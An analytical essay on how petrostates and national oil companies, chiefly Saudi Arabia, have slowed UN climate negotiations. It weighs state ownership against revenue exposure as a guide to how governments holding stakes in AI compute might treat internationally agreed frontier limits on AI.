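# Petrostates and national oil companies as a precedent for how states with public stakes in AI compute might treat limits on it

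## Public fossil-fuel holdings and how the UN climate talks decide

Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other states that own large oil and gas companies have slowed or weakened the United Nations climate negotiations since they began in 1991. Some governments now own part of the industry that supplies artificial intelligence (AI) compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power supply that developers use to train and run AI models. Should diplomats expect these governments to obstruct agreements on frontier limits in the same way? Frontier limits would be internationally agreed caps or conditions on training or using the most capable AI models.

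Saudi Arabia owns its main oil company, draws about half of its state revenue from oil, has great influence in the oil market, and negotiates under a rule that in practice lets a few determined objectors stop a decision. Any of these could explain its conduct, which makes the oil precedent hard to interpret. Of the four, only state ownership automatically applies to a government that buys shares in a data-centre company.

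### Ownership and dependence

A petrostate is a state whose budget or exports depend heavily on oil and gas. A national oil company is an oil and gas company that a state owns wholly or mainly, such as Saudi Aramco. Petrostates usually have national oil companies, but not every state with one is a petrostate. China owns CNPC, one of the world's largest, but imports most of the oil it uses. A state could also depend on taxes and royalties from private oil companies without owning any.

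A public stake is a state's ownership share in an industry's companies or assets, held directly or through a state fund. *Decarbonising states as owners*, a study of governments as shareholders in carbon industries, distinguishes portfolio stakes, usually below 10% of a company, from majority stakes that bring control. A government can sell a portfolio stake fairly easily and reinvest the money, but a majority stake in a domestic producer is much harder to give up because it is tied to national energy security.

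Revenue exposure is the share of a state's income that a treaty limit would put at risk, whether it comes from dividends, taxes or royalties. A government that taxes a private producer heavily may therefore be more exposed than one with a small shareholding. A national oil company's profit is also a poor guide to what the treasury receives. Aramco's net income rose 34.2% in the first nine months of 2026 while the Saudi government's oil revenue fell 1.3%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026).

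### How much of the industry states own

The most recent company-level figures come from the Carbon Majors database, which attributes greenhouse gas emissions to the firms that produced the fuel. Nearly nine-tenths of the emissions it counts come from customers burning what the firms sold. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* attributes 53 to 54% of the world's 2024 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to state-owned companies, and 23.7% to investor-owned companies. The ten companies with the highest emissions were all wholly or mainly state-owned. Of the top 20 entries, 16 were state-owned companies, three were investor-owned (ExxonMobil, Chevron and Shell), and one was China's cement industry, which the database treats as a single producer.

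Nine of those sixteen state companies produce oil and gas:

| Company | Owner | Share of global fossil CO₂ emissions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 4.28% |
| National Iranian Oil Company | Iran | 3.13% |
| Gazprom | Russia | 2.76% |
| Rosneft | Russia | 1.79% |
| CNPC | China | 1.70% |
| ADNOC | United Arab Emirates | 1.46% |
| Iraq National Oil Company | Iraq | 1.34% |
| Sonatrach | Algeria | 1.26% |
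| QatarEnergy | Qatar | 0.96% |

Together they account for about 18.7% of global emissions. The other seven are coal producers, six Chinese and one Indian, with about 16.8%. These seven and CNPC, which is also Chinese, account for slightly more than half of the sixteen companies' emissions. China and India are not usually called petrostates, so treating the 54% as a measure of petrostate power would greatly overstate that power.

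Emissions are also a poor measure of the reserves a state still has in the ground, which a long-term limit would strand. *Decarbonising states as owners* reports that states control more than half of global oil and gas reserves, based on sources from 2020 and 2021. InfluenceMap finds that emissions from all state-controlled production combined have exceeded those from investor-owned companies since the 1950s, four decades before there was a climate treaty.

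### What oil pays for in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil varies depending on whether it is measured by the budget, exports or the whole economy. Oil brought in SR606.5 billion in 2025, or 54.6% of state revenue, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget deficit rises to $73bn*. That was a weak year, in which oil revenue fell 20%, according to the energy newsletter MEES. The finance ministry figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3* (2026) imply a share of 52% for January to September 2026 and 45% for the third quarter alone. Non-oil revenue had not exceeded oil revenue in any quarter since 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026).

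By contrast, oil's share of Saudi merchandise exports rose to 75.4% in September 2026 from 68.6% a year earlier, according to official statistics reported in Narayanan (2026), *Saudi trade surplus widens 74.5% to $11.02bn on rising exports*.

Saudi Arabia's finance minister put the non-oil share of GDP at 57.7%, the highest on record, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Oil's share is smaller than the remaining 42.3% because Saudi statisticians count government activities and net taxes on products separately, as the breakdown in GDN Online shows. The record probably reflects both diversification and a bad year for oil. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead* that regional conflict disrupted trade in 2026, but higher prices largely made up for lower export volumes.

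Of the three measures, the budget share comes closest to revenue exposure, but it is still a rough proxy. It overstates the exposure because a climate treaty would not remove all oil income at once, but it also leaves out the "non-oil" revenue that comes from taxes on spending supported by oil money. The stakes are large either way. On 2025 figures, a 10% fall in oil revenue would cost the government about SR61 billion, a quarter of the SR245 billion deficit it expects for 2026.

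### The treaties and the missing voting rule

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It sets out aims and principles, including that developed countries should act first. Its 198 parties meet yearly as the conference of the parties, or COP, numbered from COP1 in Berlin in 1995. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of at least 5% from 1990 levels over a first period that ended in 2012. Developing countries, including Saudi Arabia, had no such targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers all parties and lets each write its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, towards the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Since then, much of the argument has been over the decisions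 each COP adopts, above all the cover decision, an overarching political text that a COP may issue at its close.

The parties adopt those decisions by consensus because the first COP could not agree on a voting rule. The Convention required COP1 to adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat's draft followed ordinary UN practice, and its rule 42 would have let parties decide by a two-thirds majority as a last resort if they could not reach consensus. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, recounts how oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed any last-resort vote, while donor and recipient countries disagreed over whether to allow votes on financial matters. COP1 ended without agreement. At every session since, parties have applied the other draft rules without formally adopting them and left rule 42 in brackets,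 so consensus remains the default. Later attempts to change this have failed.

Under the Convention, parties can amend the Convention itself, the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement by a three-quarters majority vote, though each government must then ratify the amendment. Parties may also vote on some procedural matters, such as a challenge to a chair's ruling, but they almost never do. When the chair of a subsidiary body called for a show of hands in June 2013, most delegations seem to have abstained, and Depledge suspects that many did not know what to do.

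Consensus means that the presiding officer adopts a decision without a vote when no party formally objects. Unanimity would require every party to agree. The UNFCCC has no working definition of consensus that settles whether a single remaining objector can block a decision. At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, the conference president, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia's objection, saying "consensus does not mean unanimity". A year earlier in Copenhagen, objections from six countries had prevented the COP from adopting the Copenhagen Accord. In Doha in 2012, the president brought down the gavel while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was asking for the floor. Yet the UNFCCC's executive secretary, Simon Stiell, has described a much stricter standard, in which all parties must agree on "every word, every comma, every full stop".

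So a small group of states can often block a decision, but a single state cannot count on being able to. How small the group can be depends on which states object and how willing the chair is to overrule them. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that consensus gives every party the same formal power, but parties are unequal in their ability to use it. Governments with much at stake tend to send large delegations. Poorer countries often cannot staff parallel meetings, and are especially disadvantaged when talks run into the night.

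How much harm the lack of a voting rule has done is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the talks would have gone under a two-thirds majority rule. Depledge argues that a handful of objections has led parties to abandon, dilute or postpone countless decisions, but also acknowledges that governments adopted both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without a voting rule.

### The negotiating blocs

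Countries that object rarely do so alone, because most countries negotiate through overlapping groups. The largest is the G77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that tries to agree on common positions. It includes both major oil exporters and the small island states most threatened by rising seas, so those positions are compromises between governments with opposed interests in oil.

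Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have often coordinated in the climate talks, though OPEC is not a formal group there. During the fight over the rules, they asked for a reserved seat for fossil-fuel-dependent countries on the bureau, the committee that steers the COP. Depledge reports that they got it informally, and that such a country always has a seat, usually through the Asian regional group.

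The Arab Group consists of the Arab League states, and Saudi Arabia has often spoken for it. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, which began negotiating together in 2012, include China, India and Saudi Arabia. Their main demand is that developed countries carry the heavier obligations. Saudi Arabia can therefore put forward the same position on its own behalf and through the Arab Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries and the G77. Russia belongs to none of these groups.

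"Response measures" unite oil exporters with other developing countries more than most subjects do. The phrase is the UNFCCC's term for the economic harm that climate policy may do to other countries, and it covers lost oil income as well as, for example, a tariff on a poor country's exports.

### Obstruction and hard bargaining

Obstruction means taking part in negotiations in order to slow, weaken or prevent an agreement. Procedural obstruction targets agendas, rules, meetings and timing, as when a delegation disputes the agenda for days or objects to a chair. Substantive obstruction targets the scope, framing or wording of what parties agree, for instance by replacing a clear verb with a vague one. De Pryck and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they count keeping an issue off the agenda as substantive obstruction. A dispute over the agenda can be both, but it uses up meeting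 time whatever its subject, which is a reason to class it as procedural.

Hard bargaining can look identical to obstruction, since every negotiator withholds agreement to get better terms. A hard bargainer signs once it gets terms it can accept, whereas an obstructing state gains from the delay itself and responds to a concession with a new objection. Delegations seldom announce which they are doing, so an observer has to infer it from whether a state names terms it could accept, whether it settles after getting them, and whether it raises objections on many unrelated items at once.

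The dispute over rule 42 complicates the inference. Donor countries had a clear interest in preventing recipients from outvoting them on money. But the United States and some EU countries then refused a compromise that would have required separate majorities of donors and recipients, which helped defeat the voting rule just as the oil exporters' objections did. OPEC members proposed in response that a three-fourths majority should decide everything, including finance. Donors were certain to reject this, and it is difficult to see what concession OPEC members wanted in return.

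Calling a state's conduct obstruction does not settle whether the interest behind it is legitimate, and the label can apply to many states besides petrostates. De Pryck and colleagues judge that most major emitters have held positions that could count as obstruction. They discuss the European Union and the United States, which has no national oil company, alongside Russia, China, India and Brazil. They trace obstruction to historical emissions, dependence on trade in fossil fuels, leaders' beliefs and domestic vested interests, and do not list state ownership as a separate cause.

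## Why owning an industry might lead a state to block limits on it

State ownership could still lead to obstruction in several of the ways described by De Pryck and colleagues, among others. A state that owns an industry receives its profits, holds assets that a treaty could devalue, and can fill its delegation with the company's staff. Other explanations are that rulers need oil money to stay in power, or that a country's position depends on how the cost of a treaty compares with the harm the pollution does to it. Most of these explanations apply equally to a state that owns no shares but taxes a private industry heavily.

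### Income at risk

A treaty that reduces oil use also reduces what oil exporters earn. Saudi Arabia still joined the climate treaties and is among the most active countries in the talks. Morten Flisnes offered a reason in CICERO's *Where You Stand Depends on What You Sell* (2019), a study of Saudi negotiators from 2012 to 2018: "the more they postpone, the more they earn in every year of unimpeded revenues". A government can postpone more from inside the talks than from outside. Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts adopt this explanation in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023) and add that, from the Saudi government's perspective, ambitious climate action is a greater threat than climate change.

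*Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar* (Luomi, 2009) identified four Saudi aims: to preserve oil revenue, to receive compensation for harm from climate policy, to avoid commitments, and to acquire technology and the capacity to adapt. A government that wants compensation might accept limits if it were paid enough, so the risk of losing income could lead it to bargain hard as well as to obstruct. It obstructs when nobody is willing to pay enough, or when delay is worth more than any likely offer. In both cases, the motive depends on how much revenue the government could lose, not on whether it owns the industry.

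### Regime survival

Some governments also depend on oil income to stay in power. Luomi describes the Saudi political economy as dependent on oil revenue for its stability and survival. *Decarbonising states as owners* describes a similar dependence in Kuwait, where ruling elites use oil income to maintain their legitimacy. The study measures a state's carbon holdings by multiplying its ownership share in each company by that company's revenue. By this measure, the holdings of Kuwait and Azerbaijan exceed their annual GDP.

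The same loss of income could therefore matter much more to one government than to another. A government could replace lost oil income by taxing its citizens, but rulers who have never done so have reason to worry about what citizens would demand in return. Where a legislature or rival elites can check how the ruler spends oil money, the money is less useful for holding on to power, so the ruler should have less motive to block limits on oil.

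Ownership gives a state political benefits that its budget does not record. Benoit (2019), in *Engaging State-Owned Enterprises in Climate Action*, notes that governments use state companies to provide jobs, sell cheap fuel at home and, in some cases, fund political elites. A government that only taxes a private producer would find it harder to demand these favours. Lost revenue would therefore account for most of what that government would lose under a treaty, whereas for an owner, revenue figures may leave out much of the company's political value.

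### Assets that a treaty would devalue

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between two groups of owners, each trying to protect its assets at the other's expense. "Climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, lose value when governments restrict emissions, while "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value when governments do not. Many owners hold both kinds, so their position depends on the mix and on how cheaply they can change it.

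The theory also assumes that valuable assets bring political power. Their owners can afford to lobby, and even without lobbying, policymakers hesitate to damage an important industry. A policy that devalues oil fields therefore also weakens their owners' ability to oppose the next policy. If this is right, owners have a reason to fight even a weak first agreement, because losing would leave them less able to fight a stronger one.

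Colgan and colleagues call the contest "existential" when the asset is central to its owner and could lose all its value. How hard the owner fights then depends partly on whether it can leave the business, and Saudi Arabia could hardly leave oil without a large loss on its reserves. Most other public holdings would also be hard to give up. Almost 78% of state capital in carbon industries is in majority stakes and only about 8% in portfolio stakes, according to *Decarbonising states as owners*.

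The theory also distinguishes obstruction from free riding, the usual explanation for weak climate agreements. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions while it avoids the cost of cutting its own. An oil exporter loses money when other countries cut, because they are its customers. Saudi Arabia was exempt from the Kyoto targets, but the exemption did not protect its exports to countries that had targets. Saudi Arabia has tried to undermine the scientific case for limiting warming to 1.5°C, which Colgan and colleagues therefore interpret as an attempt to stop anyone from acting.

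The evidence for the two halves of the theory is uneven. Researchers have documented fossil-fuel companies' lobbying in detail, but van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that owners of vulnerable assets have mostly not organised as the theory predicts. Banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels and have left climate initiatives, ski resorts have rarely campaigned for climate policy, and highly exposed coastal states continue to vote for parties that deny climate change. This is a serious problem for a general theory of climate politics, but less so for explaining petrostates, which hold the assets whose owners have mobilised. Still, it shows that knowing an asset is threatened is not enough to predict what its owner will do. Colgan and colleagues call the balance of assets a first approximation, and note that oil-rich Norway is relatively favourable to climate policy.

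The theory also applies to private owners. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. A state that owns an industry can defend it directly in negotiations, whereas a private company has to lobby a government. Public ownership may also remove opposition at home. In Canada, oil interests compete with others for control of national policy, but Colgan and colleagues expect much less of a contest in Saudi Arabia, which is wholly committed to oil production.

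### Costs weighed against damage

An older theory treats each country as a single decision-maker that compares two quantities. One is its ecological vulnerability, meaning the damage it suffers from the pollution. The other is its abatement cost, meaning what it would pay to reduce the pollution. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed the theory in 1994, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, restated it and reviewed the tests. Countries fall into four groups:

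| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers demand strict rules and draggers are the least enthusiastic about them, with the other two groups in between. Countries can change groups when cheaper technology lowers abatement costs or when new information changes how vulnerable a government believes its country to be. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after learning how badly its forests were damaged.

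The theory fitted the negotiations on the ozone layer well. On acid rain it explained how the pushers behaved, but most countries in the other three groups were passive. When Rowlands applied it to climate policy in 1995, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. He distinguished three kinds of behaviour, so random guessing would have been right for about eight countries. That is weak support, although Rowlands had to estimate both quantities from the rough data then available.

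A petrostate with little concern about warming is clearly a dragger. Saudi Arabia is harder to classify. It is getting hotter and its groundwater is falling, which should make it an intermediate, but Depledge and colleagues report that its government has consistently played down the effects of warming and exaggerated the cost of preventing it. The theory can fit this case if vulnerability means perceived vulnerability, but one would still have to explain why the government perceives so little.

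The theory also doesn't explain exporters well. Abatement cost is what a country pays to reduce its own pollution, but Saudi Arabia's main loss would come from reductions elsewhere. A dragger is also only reluctant, and the two quantities don't explain why a reluctant state would try to stop other countries from acting, unless the measure of cost also includes lost exports. With that change, the theory becomes a version of the income argument in which a state weighs lost income against climate damage.

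### Negotiators from the company

According to Depledge and colleagues, the Saudi delegation has always consisted largely of officials from the energy ministry, which has close ties to Saudi Aramco. Ayman Shasly, the country's chief climate negotiator in 2018, came from Aramco itself, E&E News reported in *U.S. ‘love affair’ with Saudi Arabia delays climate action*.

Such staffing gives the delegation skill and continuity. De Pryck and colleagues observe that poorer countries bring fewer legal and scientific experts and replace their negotiators more often, so they lose knowledge of earlier rounds. A large oil company can supply people who understand energy markets and stay for years. Staffing could also change what the government wants. If the people who estimate the cost of a treaty have spent their careers in the oil industry, they may overestimate that cost, and ministers may have nobody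 else to ask. The government could then obstruct the treaty more than its finances justify.

This explanation depends on ownership more than the others do, though a government could also rely on advice from private companies. It is difficult to prove, because a government that had already decided to defend its oil income would also send oil experts, so the make-up of the delegation may be a result of the policy. The exaggerated cost estimates are not proof either, since a negotiator who knew the true cost would have reason to exaggerate it. Better evidence would come from comparing states that depend on oil revenue to a similar degree but have different ministries leading their delegations, or from a state that moved the task from one ministry to another.

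### Why an owner might accept limits more easily

Ownership could also make limits easier to impose. A government can order a company it owns to change, whereas to change a private oil company it must pass a law, survive the lobbying against it and perhaps defend it in court. *Decarbonising states as owners* suggests that states could set stricter climate goals for their own companies and so avoid long conflicts with private firms. Colgan and colleagues mention nationalising utilities as one way to compensate owners who would otherwise resist.

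The Danish state energy company Ørsted sold almost all its fossil-fuel assets within about a decade and invested in renewable power, which shows that a state company can change direction. But selling assets may leave them in use. Energinet, another Danish state company, bought Ørsted's oil and gas infrastructure in 2017.

Benoit agrees that governments could in theory use their shareholder rights to order their companies to decarbonise, but finds that they have generally not done so. He gives three reasons: many governments put short-term growth and other goals first, some are reluctant to interfere in company management, and many state companies have enough political influence to resist. National oil companies are especially difficult to redirect. A state bus company can buy electric buses and still do its job, but many governments created their oil companies to extract oil and earn money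 from it. Some of these companies also pay for their own investments, so the government cannot use funding as leverage. The power to give orders therefore matters only if the government wants to use it, and a government that depends heavily on oil revenue has little reason to.

A state can also own an industry that gains from limits. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries hoping to sell pollution-control technology favoured stricter rules on ozone and acid rain.

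State ownership may also make direct compensation easier, because other countries can negotiate with one party that both bears the loss and decides whether to sign. Colgan and colleagues compare climate policy with the abolition of slavery, in which Britain's Parliament paid slave owners, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. But compensating oil states would take very large sums. The 10% fall in Saudi oil revenue considered earlier comes to about $16 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the $100 billion a year that developed countries promised to all developing countries for climate action. They missed that target in 2020 and 2021. Depledge and colleagues report that donors do not want to pay oil exporters for lost revenue. A state may also refuse a fair offer because it expects a better one later.

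### The value of one year's delay

An example with invented numbers shows how much an objection that delays a treaty can be worth, and how little this depends on who owns the shares. Suppose an industry makes 10 billion a year in pre-tax profit and pays out all of it, and a treaty would cut that profit by 30%.

If the state owns the whole industry, it earns 10 billion a year without the treaty and 7 billion with it, so a one-year delay is worth 3 billion. Even a procedural tactic with a one-in-ten chance of causing that delay has an expected value of 300 million, far more than it costs to send a delegation.

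If the state owns 10% of the industry and collects no tax from it, it earns 1 billion a year, and a one-year delay is worth 300 million. If it owns no shares but takes 60% of the profit in tax, it earns 6 billion a year, and the same delay is worth 1.8 billion, six times as much.

The revenue exposure figures in the table are based on a total income of 20 billion for the first three states. The table also adds a full owner with a much larger budget.

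| Invented state | Yearly income from the industry | Value of one year's delay | Total state income | Revenue exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full owner, small budget | 10 billion | 3 billion | 20 billion | 15% |
| 10% shareholder, no tax | 1 billion | 0.3 billion | 20 billion | 1.5% |
| No shares, 60% tax | 6 billion | 1.8 billion | 20 billion | 9% |
| Full owner, large budget | 10 billion | 3 billion | 500 billion | 0.6% |

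Both states that fully own their industry gain 3 billion from delay, but the treaty would force one into a fiscal crisis and barely affect the other. The state that owns nothing is 15 times as exposed as the full owner with the large budget.

Most real governments both own shares and collect taxes. If *t* is the tax rate and *d* is the state's shareholding, the state receives the tax plus its share of what remains:

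state's share of profit = *t* + *d*(1 − *t*)

With a 60% tax and a 10% shareholding, the state's share is 64%. Buying a tenth of the industry would therefore raise the taxing state's gain from a year's delay only slightly, from 1.8 billion to 1.92 billion. A full owner's share is 100% whatever the tax rate, because the tax only moves money from one public account to another.

The total is the same if the treaty takes effect gradually. Suppose the cut grows by three percentage points a year until it reaches 30%. Postponing the schedule by a year saves the full owner 300 million in each of ten years, or 3 billion in total, though the later savings are worth less today.

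The calculation omits two things that could change the ranking. The first is the damage that a year's delay does to the state itself. If that damage were 2 billion, the full owner would still gain 1 billion from delay, but the taxing state would lose 200 million. The second is that the 10% shareholder can sell its shares, perhaps before the market expects a treaty. The taxing state, which cannot sell its right to tax, may therefore be more committed to the industry's survival than a government that owns part of it.

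### What ownership and exposure each predict

The "ownership" explanation attributes obstruction to holding and controlling the company, through its staff, its political uses and the government's direct interest in its assets. The "exposure" explanation attributes it to revenue exposure alone. They lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Ownership explanation | Exposure explanation |
|---|---|---|
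| The state owns a large producer but would lose little of its income | It obstructs | It has little reason to obstruct |
| The state has no shares but depends on taxes from the industry | It obstructs less than an equally exposed owner | It obstructs as much as an equally exposed owner |
| The state sells the company but raises taxes to keep its income the same | Obstruction declines | Nothing changes |
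| The state keeps the company but finds other sources of income | Nothing changes | Obstruction declines |
| Other countries offer to replace all the lost income | It continues to object | It settles, if it trusts the offer |

If states that own their companies can redirect them more easily, they should obstruct limits less than equally exposed states that only collect taxes. The explanations can also combine. For example, ownership might have no effect when exposure is low, but make a highly exposed state more effective at obstructing limits by supplying it with expert negotiators.

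Most petrostates have both a national oil company and high revenue exposure, so they cannot help decide between these predictions. *Decarbonising states as owners* finds that the largest state owners of carbon assets also tend to have the largest holdings relative to GDP. The informative cases are countries that have one without the other, such as Norway and the United States, and countries where one changed while the other stayed the same.

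Silence in the negotiations is also hard to interpret. Depledge and colleagues report that other countries benefit from hiding behind Saudi Arabia's objections, and that Saudi Arabia tends to stay quiet when a dispute between larger powers is already slowing the talks. A highly exposed state may therefore appear cooperative only because another country is obstructing the talks.

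## Saudi Arabia's negotiating record, 1991 to 2018

From 1991 to 2018, Saudi delegates often objected in the talks on the Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and at the meetings where governments approve summaries of climate science. Depledge (2008), in *Striving for No*, used Saudi Arabia as an example of a delegation that may take part in negotiations to prevent an agreement, although scholars of international relations often assume that negotiators want one of some kind. She ended by asking whether Saudi Arabia was moving beyond obstruction. Flisnes, who counted obstructive acts from 2012 to 2018, concluded that it was not.

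Much of the evidence comes from people who disliked what the Saudis were doing. *An Analysis of the Role of OPEC as a G77 Member* (Dessai, 2004), written for the environmental group WWF, relies on ten confidential interviews, mostly with delegates from developing countries. Depledge and colleagues draw on Dessai, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Daily records such as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) are more neutral, but their reporters cannot follow closed meetings. Together these sources are good evidence of the Saudi delegation's methods and reasonable evidence of its intentions, but they cannot establish how the talks would have gone without it.

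### Oil officials and private lobbyists

The petroleum minister, Ali Al-Naimi, oversaw Saudi climate policy for many years (Chemnick 2018, *Oil kingdom and a 'high priest' stall action for 30 years*). Mohammad Al-Sabban, who led the delegation at a decisive scientific meeting in 1995, came from the same ministry and had studied economics in the United States. Ayman Shasly, the negotiator from Aramco, was also a consultant to the ministry (Hickman 2018, *The Carbon Brief Interview*). Kuwait also sent oil-ministry officials, while Nigeria and Indonesia sent a mix of staff from their environment ministries and national oil companies.

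In the 1990s Saudi officials worked closely with private lobbyists. The best known was Don Pearlman, a Washington lawyer and former Reagan administration official. He headed the Climate Council, an industry group, and kept its clients secret. Observers repeatedly saw him going through draft texts with Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates. In February 1995 governments at the talks in New York complained that lobbyists were carrying instructions to OPEC delegations, and UN officials ordered all lobbyists off the negotiating floor. Pearlman left only after an official threatened to call the guards.

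Dessai takes many of these stories from the climate campaigner Jeremy Leggett, who was not a neutral witness. But Houghton, who co-chaired the 1995 scientific meeting, also recalled in *Nature* in 2008 that industry representatives had worked closely with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates. Private coal and oil companies evidently wanted much the same outcome as the Saudi government.

### Objections, postponements and late ratification

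Saudi Arabia may have come to oppose a voting rule partly by accident. Farhana Yamin, a lawyer working with small island states in the early 1990s, told Chemnick that few delegates had read the draft rule, which allowed a supermajority vote as a last resort. At a briefing, Yamin mentioned that the islands' proposal for stronger action would pass more easily without a consensus requirement. Saudi delegates were listening, and later insisted on consensus. Yamin thinks they would eventually have worked out the rule's effect themselves. If Yamin's recollection is right, the Saudi delegates understood from the start that the rule mattered because it could let a majority adopt stronger commitments.

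Most of Saudi Arabia's procedural objections were smaller complaints about meetings that ran late or overlapped, untranslated documents, and topics that were not on the agenda. Other countries raise such objections too, often with good reason, but Depledge and colleagues judge that Saudi Arabia did so opportunistically, and that this helped it pose as a champion of poorer countries.

Saudi delegates blocked proposals for workshops and technical studies on fuel for international ships and aircraft, and objected when the UN's aviation and shipping agencies wanted to address climate meetings. The parties made almost no progress on the subject in thirty years. On 8 December 2018 they postponed it again under rule 16 of the draft rules, which carries unfinished business over to the next session. Earth Negotiations Bulletin did not record who was responsible for that postponement.

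The timing of Saudi Arabia's treaty decisions fits the idea that it could delay more from inside the talks. It joined the Convention just in time to take part in COP1, and ratified the Paris Agreement one day before it came into force. OPEC members joined the Kyoto Protocol only once they knew it would take effect, according to research cited by De Pryck and colleagues. States without a national oil company can also try to shape a treaty they don't want. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but it kept attending Kyoto meetings and sometimes blocked items there.

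Taking part in the climate negotiations also allowed Saudi officials to hold useful positions. In 2018 Sarah Baashan of Saudi Arabia co-chaired the working group drafting much of the rulebook for the Paris Agreement. Meetings did not always stall when a Saudi official chaired them, and this group finished its session on time and passed its texts to the conference president.

### Response measures and the delay to adaptation

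In Article 4.8 of the Convention, governments promised "full consideration" of the needs of developing countries harmed either by climate change or by measures taken in response to it. The article lists countries ranging from small islands and drought-prone states to economies that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels. Dessai reports that OPEC members demanded the article in exchange for supporting the Convention.

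Before the Kyoto conference in 1997, OPEC members asked for a fund to compensate developing countries for losses from developed countries' climate policies. The G77 included the fund in its joint position to win OPEC's support, but developed countries rejected it. OPEC members then tried and failed to persuade the rest of the G77 to package the fund with the clean development mechanism, a scheme for financing emission cuts in developing countries.

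They did obtain two weaker provisions, Articles 2.3 and 3.14 of the protocol, which commit developed countries to "strive" to minimise the harm their policies do to developing countries. At COP7 in Marrakech in 2001 they added a requirement that developed countries report on these efforts each year. They wanted the enforcement branch to consider the reports, but developed countries insisted on the milder facilitative branch.

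So far this looks like hard bargaining, since OPEC members made demands, accepted less and let the agreements go ahead. The case for calling it obstruction rests more on "parallel progress", the Saudi demand that no item should advance unless another advanced equally. Saudi Arabia applied this to adaptation, which means protecting people from climate impacts such as drought and rising seas, and tied it to payments for oil exporters. Donors would not pay exporters, so the link delayed money for countries that had no oil to sell.

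The Special Climate Change Fund is the best-documented example. At Marrakech, parties agreed that it would pay for adaptation, technology transfer, work in certain sectors and help for oil exporters to diversify their economies, and they planned to adopt detailed guidance at COP9 in Milan in 2003. When the negotiating group's chairs presented a draft there, the European Union refused to fund diversification, arguing that some member countries' laws prohibited it. The G77 called this backtracking on Marrakech, and even Argentina and China took OPEC's side in plenary. The dispute went to the COP president. On the last day, parties gave adaptation top priority, approved support for technology transfer and postponed diversification for a year.

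Dessai concludes that some OPEC members, such as Iran, saw a real opportunity in the diversification money, whereas Saudi Arabia used the issue to create deadlock. But the EU was trying to withdraw something it had already agreed to, and a country that sincerely wanted the money would also have objected. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of obstruction than the years of linkage around it. The complaints continued at COP10 in 2004, when Jennifer Morgan of WWF compared OPEC's place in the G77 to that of "a fox in the henhouse" (Valente 2004, *OPEC Hinders Aid for the Developing World*).

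The closest test of how much the linkage held back adaptation funding came in 2001, when parties loosened it by setting up a fund for the least developed countries that was largely separate from response measures. Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi climate expert, told Chemnick that poor countries had struggled for years to separate the two issues. The issues that remained linked were still stuck in 2004. This suggests that the linkage caused delay, although donors may also have found it easier to agree on help for the poorest countries.

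Developed countries share the blame for slow progress on adaptation. De Pryck and colleagues report that the United States, the European Union and Australia resisted giving adaptation its own place in the negotiations for years, and that industrialised countries called for more studies and questioned whether particular damage was due to climate change. Negotiations on adaptation might have moved slowly even if Saudi Arabia had never mentioned response measures.

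Saudi Arabia still used this tactic in the Paris talks. In 2015 the United States wanted larger emerging economies to help pay for poorer countries' transition away from fossil fuels. According to Juhasz's *Suicidal Tendencies*, Saudi Arabia replied that it was not a developed country, and refused to discuss long-term emission goals or a periodic review of its own climate plan until the United States dropped the demand. By then, response measures were a permanent part of the talks. In one count of agenda items, they were the fourth most discussed substantive issue, ahead of adaptation and science.

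### Influence through the G77

OPEC members chaired the New York branch of the G77, which matters most in the climate talks, in five of the seven years from 1998 to 2004. Indonesia, Nigeria, Iran, Venezuela and Qatar each held the chair, but Saudi Arabia did not. Most of Dessai's interviewees attributed this partly to money, since the chair is expensive to run and OPEC members could afford it. One delegate suggested that India, China and Brazil could get their way without the chair. OPEC members had more to gain from it because they risked isolation among developing countries.

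Lower positions also gave OPEC countries influence. In the Kyoto talks, OPEC supplied four of the 17 members of the G77's working group on policies and measures, including both coordinators, who came from Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Interviewees told Dessai that coordinators from OPEC countries sometimes drafted text without consulting the rest of a group, or spoke for the G77 without a mandate. Sometimes Saudi Arabia did not attend a meeting, which left the G77 without a position. Small island states began speaking immediately after the G77 chair in plenary to correct anything said in their name.

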